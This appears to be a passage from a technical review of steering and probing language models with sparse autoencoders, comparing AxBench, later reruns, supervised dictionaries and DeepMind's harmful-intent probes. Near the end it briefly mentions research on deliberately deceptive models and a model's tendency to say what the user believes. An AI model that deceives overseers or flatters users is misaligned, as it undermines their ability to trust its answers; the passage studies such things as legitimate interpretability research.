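| No good latents | The best set that a search with labels finds in the dictionary, and a direction learned from the same labels | The learned direction does much better |
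| No adequate edit | The learned direction, and prompting or fine-tuning | Prompting or fine-tuning does much better |

Let r be the score of an ordinary selection rule, b that of the best set, d that of the learned direction and p that of prompting. The gap between prompting and the ordinary rule is then

p − r = (b − r) + (d − b) + (p − d)

The terms in brackets estimate how much of the failure is due to selection, to the dictionary and to activation edits in general. They are not exact, because a search can miss good sets of latents and training can find a poor direction.

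### AxBench

The best-known evidence against steering with sparse autoencoders comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for the Gemma Scope dictionaries, 500 for each of four layers (10 and 20 in the chat version of Gemma-2 2B, and 20 and 31 in the chat version of Gemma-2 9B). *AxBench* tested sparse autoencoders on each concept by using the latent with that label, without first checking whether the label was right or whether the latent had any effect on the output.

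The rival methods learned from 144 examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast. The data for one concept cost less than a cent, at under $0.00006 per example.

The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method must distinguish texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, including hard cases where a related word appears in a different sense. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In steering, the model answers ten instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the strength for each concept, then scored the answers to the other five on the 0-to-2 scale that combines fluency, following the instruction and including the concept.

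The table gives averages over the four layers. Full fine-tuning covers only Gemma-2 2B and 20 concepts.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a learned edit to the activations | — | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | — | 0.676 |
| LoRA | — | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
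| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means here is a vector added to the activations, as in CAA. It steered better than the labelled latent, but not on every concept, winning 58.7% of the comparisons (counting ties as half a win) and only 52.2% at layer 31 of the larger model.

Wu and colleagues also used the 144 examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, which gave sparse autoencoders the same information as the other methods. This changed only the selection rule, so it tests whether the labels had led to the wrong latents. They often had for detection, where the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The linear probe, which uses no dictionary, also had nearly the best detection score in the table but the worst steering score. Selecting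 latents by their activations therefore seems unlikely to fix steering, but selecting them by their effects might.

Prompting scored 0.729 higher than the labelled latents. ReFT-r1, the best learned direction, scored 0.378 higher than the latents and 0.351 lower than prompting. About half of the shortfall would therefore remain even if someone found latents that steered as well as ReFT-r1. The other half is due to selection and the dictionary together. AxBench doesn't show how much each contributes, because Wu and colleagues did not search the dictionaries for the latents that steer best.

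Activation edits can achieve at least part of the half above ReFT-r1. LoReFT, which edits activations more flexibly than by adding one fixed direction, scored 0.701 and 0.722 at the two layers on Gemma-2 2B, about the same as prompting (0.698 and 0.731). On the 9B model it scored 0.777 and 0.764, while prompting scored 1.075 and 1.072. The larger model is presumably better at following prompts, so an edit has to score higher to match prompting.

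The sparse autoencoders were also at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to selection. None were available for the chat version of Gemma-2 2B, so Wu and colleagues used ones trained on the base model. They also say that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single tokens and miss abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the poor result.

### What the output filter removed

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on the 9B model with the same concepts and latents. They then discarded every concept-latent pair whose latent had a low output score, which measures how much amplifying a latent raises the probability of its own tokens.

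| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper reports a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench, where the same latents had scored 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. But 29% of the improvement at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31 was already present before any latents were filtered out. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered scores, the strictest filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

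Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher because they sampled different instructions or because the language model that rates the texts is unstable. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and took some of the instructions from other datasets. Another likely reason is the order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each text's three ratings and then averages over texts, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's texts and then take the harmonic mean of the averages. Suppose one text gets 2 for the concept and 0 for following the instruction, another gets 0 and 2, and both get 2 for fluency. AxBench's method gives both texts 0. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first never lowers the score, and it raises the score most when texts that express the concept more strongly follow the instruction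 less well, as often happens in steering.

The filter also removes a concept along with its latent. Dropping the weak latents raises the average without making any concept easier to steer, as happened when Kulkarni and colleagues pruned their dictionary. Someone who wanted one of the discarded concepts still has no latent for it. The result does show that the output score predicts which latents will fail, which is useful to know before trying them. To show that better selection can make a concept steerable, a test would have to keep all 500 concepts and use the score to choose among several candidate latents for each.

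Arad and colleagues compare their results on the concepts that survived the filter with the averages that Wu and colleagues reported for other methods on all the concepts, without rescoring those methods on the surviving ones. The surviving concepts may well be easier for every method, since a latent that strongly promotes a few tokens probably represents something a model can mention in a word or two. Arad and colleagues also don't give the number of surviving pairs, and the dip at layer 20 between thresholds of 0.001 and 0.1 suggests that the averages are noisy.

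With these reservations, the filtered latents scored higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31 (0.470 against 0.401). At layer 20, Arad and colleagues claim that the filtered latents reached 90.7% of the best method's performance. That figure matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630, which lowers the figure to 86.7%. Prompting scored about twice as high as the filtered latents at both layers.

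### Latents matched to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the selection more thoroughly in May 2026. They ignored the existing labels and matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They used eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and dictionaries with 131,000 latents for layers 17 and 32 of the chat version of Gemma-2 9B. For each forum, the procedure is as follows:

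1. Measure on what share of a post's tokens each latent fires. Predict that the post has a given tag if the share exceeds a threshold.
2. Score every pair of latent and tag by how well these predictions match the real tags, using the best threshold for each pair.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs.

The score in step 2 is a modified F1:

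F = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), with w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of posts where the latent correctly predicts the tag, FP the number where it wrongly predicts the tag, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a constant that Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so one false positive counts as much as ten missed posts. The rule therefore favours latents that fire heavily on one topic and little elsewhere, even if they miss many posts about it.

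They then clamped each selected latent at 20 different strengths while the model answered 20 instructions, and chose the strength by cross-validation. On several forums, the average score was about equal to AxBench's for LoRA. With a latent for alcohol clamped, the model still translated "good evening" into French but added a warning to drink responsibly, and the answer scored 1.5. With a latent for China clamped, it answered a request for sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The guide got full marks for the concept but an overall score of 0 because it ignored the instruction.

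Jørgensen and Hansen ran a better control than the filtered rerun, steering with 100 random latents under their Neuronpedia labels. These scored about as poorly as in AxBench, so a more lenient evaluation isn't the only reason the selected latents scored higher. The random latents came from less sparse dictionaries, but in a separate test sparsity made little difference.

Easier concepts explain part of the improvement. Prompting also did better with the Stack Exchange tags than with the Neuronpedia labels, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier for the model to process than a machine-written description. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, so simpler wording doesn't explain all of the improvement.

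They also gave the selected latents their old Neuronpedia labels, and these latents still steered better than random ones, even when they had been selected without the output score. Using that score added only a modest improvement. It is surprising that selection helped without it, because in AxBench choosing latents by how well they detect a concept did not help at all. The difference may be that AxBench fixed the concept and looked for the best latent, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept whichever 50 pairs matched best. Their procedure therefore picks out the concepts a dictionary can steer, which appear to be popular topics. They suggest that popular topics may be more common in the dictionary's training data, and so more likely to get a latent. An editor who already has a concept in mind can't select for steerable concepts in this way.

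The title of Jørgensen and Hansen's paper says that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but their comparisons don't establish this. Prompting, the only rival they tested on the same tags, still did better. They didn't test difference vectors on the tags. LoRA's score comes from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers, and LoRA might also have done better on a tag like baseball than on a machine-written description. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one strength for all latents and that choosing a strength for each latent is an improvement, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength in AxBench separately for each concept.

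The procedure also failed to produce good steering on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries. The selection rule was the same, so the cause probably lies in the dictionaries, the model or the edit. Some of the low scores on Gemma may be judging errors. When a latent for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge scored the output 0 for the concept.

### A supervised dictionary as a ceiling

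Unlike these experiments, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) measures the best result that a dictionary allows. It does so on a small task that researchers understand unusually well. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work found that the model's solution depends on which name occurs once, which occurs twice, and which of the two comes first.

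Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from this knowledge. The direction for a name is

u(name) = average activation on prompts with that name − average activation on all prompts

Changing "Mary" to "Alice" means subtracting u(Mary) and adding u(Alice). To check the edit, activations from a prompt that really contains "Alice" are inserted in place of the original ones. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next word with the edited activations as with the inserted ones.

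They then made the same changes with sparse autoencoders, removing one latent and adding another, and chose the two latents in different ways. One was a search with access to the answer. If x is the activation vector for Mary, x* the one for Alice, and f and g are the latents' activations on the two prompts, the search looks for the sets R and A that minimise

‖x − (sum of fᵢdᵢ over R) + (sum of gᵢdᵢ over A) − x*‖²

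The other way was to pick the latents that best detect "Mary" and "Alice", which is what someone editing the model would have to do without the second prompt.

This design separates the effect of selection from the effect of the dictionary. With the basic ReLU autoencoders, even the search did markedly worse than the supervised directions, and allowing more latents helped only marginally, so the right latents were apparently missing. Gated and especially TopK autoencoders came close to the supervised directions when the search chose the latents. They did less well when the choice depended on detection, so for these dictionaries some of the loss was due to selection. Since the results differed between types of autoencoder on the same model and task, a single verdict on sparse autoencoders looks doubtful.

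The good result needed favourable conditions. Makelov and colleagues trained the autoencoders on sentences from this one task, and set the TopK version to use three latents at a time, the same number as in the supervised dictionary. ReLU autoencoders trained on ordinary web text, the kind an editor normally has, did even worse than ReLU autoencoders trained on the task. The search minimises the distance to the target activation rather than the error in the model's output, so another choice of latents might do better.

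A swap can also succeed without isolating a name or the order. If a dictionary had a separate latent for every combination of names and order, replacing one latent would replace the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, and compared that with how much the supervised edit removed.

### Letting gradient descent choose

The search in that experiment needs a target activation for every edit, which is rarely available for open-ended behaviour. An early prototype by another researcher replaces hand-designed selection with training. It multiplies each latent's activation by a learned factor sᵢ, so that with the error term kept, the edit is

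x′ = x + (s₁ − 1) f₁d₁ + (s₂ − 1) f₂d₂ + …

A factor of 1 leaves a latent unchanged, 0 ablates it and 3 triples it. Training uses an ordinary fine-tuning objective, such as preferring the better of two answers, but adjusts only the factors. Afterwards, the editor can list the latents whose factors changed most and read their labels. If most of these labels have nothing to do with the task, then either the labels are wrong or the latents do something the labels don't mention.

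In a trial on Gemma-2 2B, the loss fell noticeably within 20 steps. The researcher says the work has no major proof of concept yet and had not compared it with other methods. A factor receives a gradient only when its latent fires, so factors for rare latents learn slowly and erratically. Multiplying an inactive latent also leaves it inactive, so the method can weaken or strengthen what the model already represents on a given text, but it can't, for example, introduce the Golden Gate Bridge into a conversation about cooking.

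The researcher argues that a failure would be informative because it would persist despite direct optimisation, and would therefore count against steering in general. But it would count only against rescaling latents in that dictionary, since a learned direction might still work. A success would also need careful interpretation, because a dictionary has many more directions than the activation vector has dimensions. An edit that can add any amount of each direction can approximate almost any learned vector, even if no latent represents the concept. Rescaling is more restricted, but with tens of thousands of factors it might still combine many small changes into an edit that no label explains. Even the smallest of the learned masks for city attributes kept more latents than Gemma-2 2B's activation vector has dimensions. Limiting the number of changed factors and running a control with a random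 dictionary would show whether the trained latents matter.

### Probes for harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a related use of latents, detecting prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. They expected a classifier based on a few latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe on the full activation vector. They reasoned that the probe could fit any accidental difference in its training data, while a few well-chosen latents should capture only the main concepts.

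The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training set. At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2 9B, the linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did worse. Classifiers with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but generalised less well to the new ones, the opposite of what the team expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data helped but did not close the gap.

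The linear probe's success shows that the information was in the activations. Picking latents by their difference in means gave similar results to picking them by a regression that favours few latents. This is some evidence against selection as the explanation, though both rules use only activations. A probe on the reconstructed activations did slightly worse than one on the originals, so the autoencoder had lost a little of the information. The team thought that the autoencoder might have failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or that the model might have no single concept of it and the probe might combine many others.

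These results, along with AxBench, the failed attempts at unlearning and other work on probing, led the team to reduce its emphasis on sparse autoencoders, at least for the short term. It planned to work on other subjects, such as comparing a model before and after training and studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. The team did not call the method useless, and had used its own latents to discover a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking for question marks. Correcting this flaw also helped the linear probe, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the latents.

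Sam Marks, the first author of the SHIFT paper, disputed what the probing experiments show. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not give classifiers that generalise better than a linear probe. In his view, the experiments test a claim about classification rather than sparse autoencoders, namely that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few understandable concepts. He would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use, as SHIFT does. A DeepMind researcher replied that sparse autoencoders should be useful for tasks that matter. The researcher said a result slightly below the probe's would have been fine, but a large gap suggests that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

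Marks's objection seems right about an ideal dictionary, but the reply seems right about existing dictionaries. The experiment is weak evidence either way about editing. In AxBench, the linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so we can infer little about how well a latent would steer from its losing to a probe at detection.

Marks also said he expects latents to have an advantage when an editor knows about an unwanted signal but has no data that isolate it, as with gender in the SHIFT experiment. A supervised method can't be used for comparison in such a case, because it has no labels from which to learn a direction. Deleting gendered words succeeded, but he thought this did not weaken the argument.

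Another commenter doubted that the situation would arise often, since anyone willing to put effort into interpreting latents could collect the missing data instead. The objection is fair for gender, where balanced biographies are easy to find. It is weaker for another of Marks's examples, separating a model's tendency to say what it believes from its tendency to say what the user believes. People would have to know where their own beliefs are wrong to label examples of that difference.
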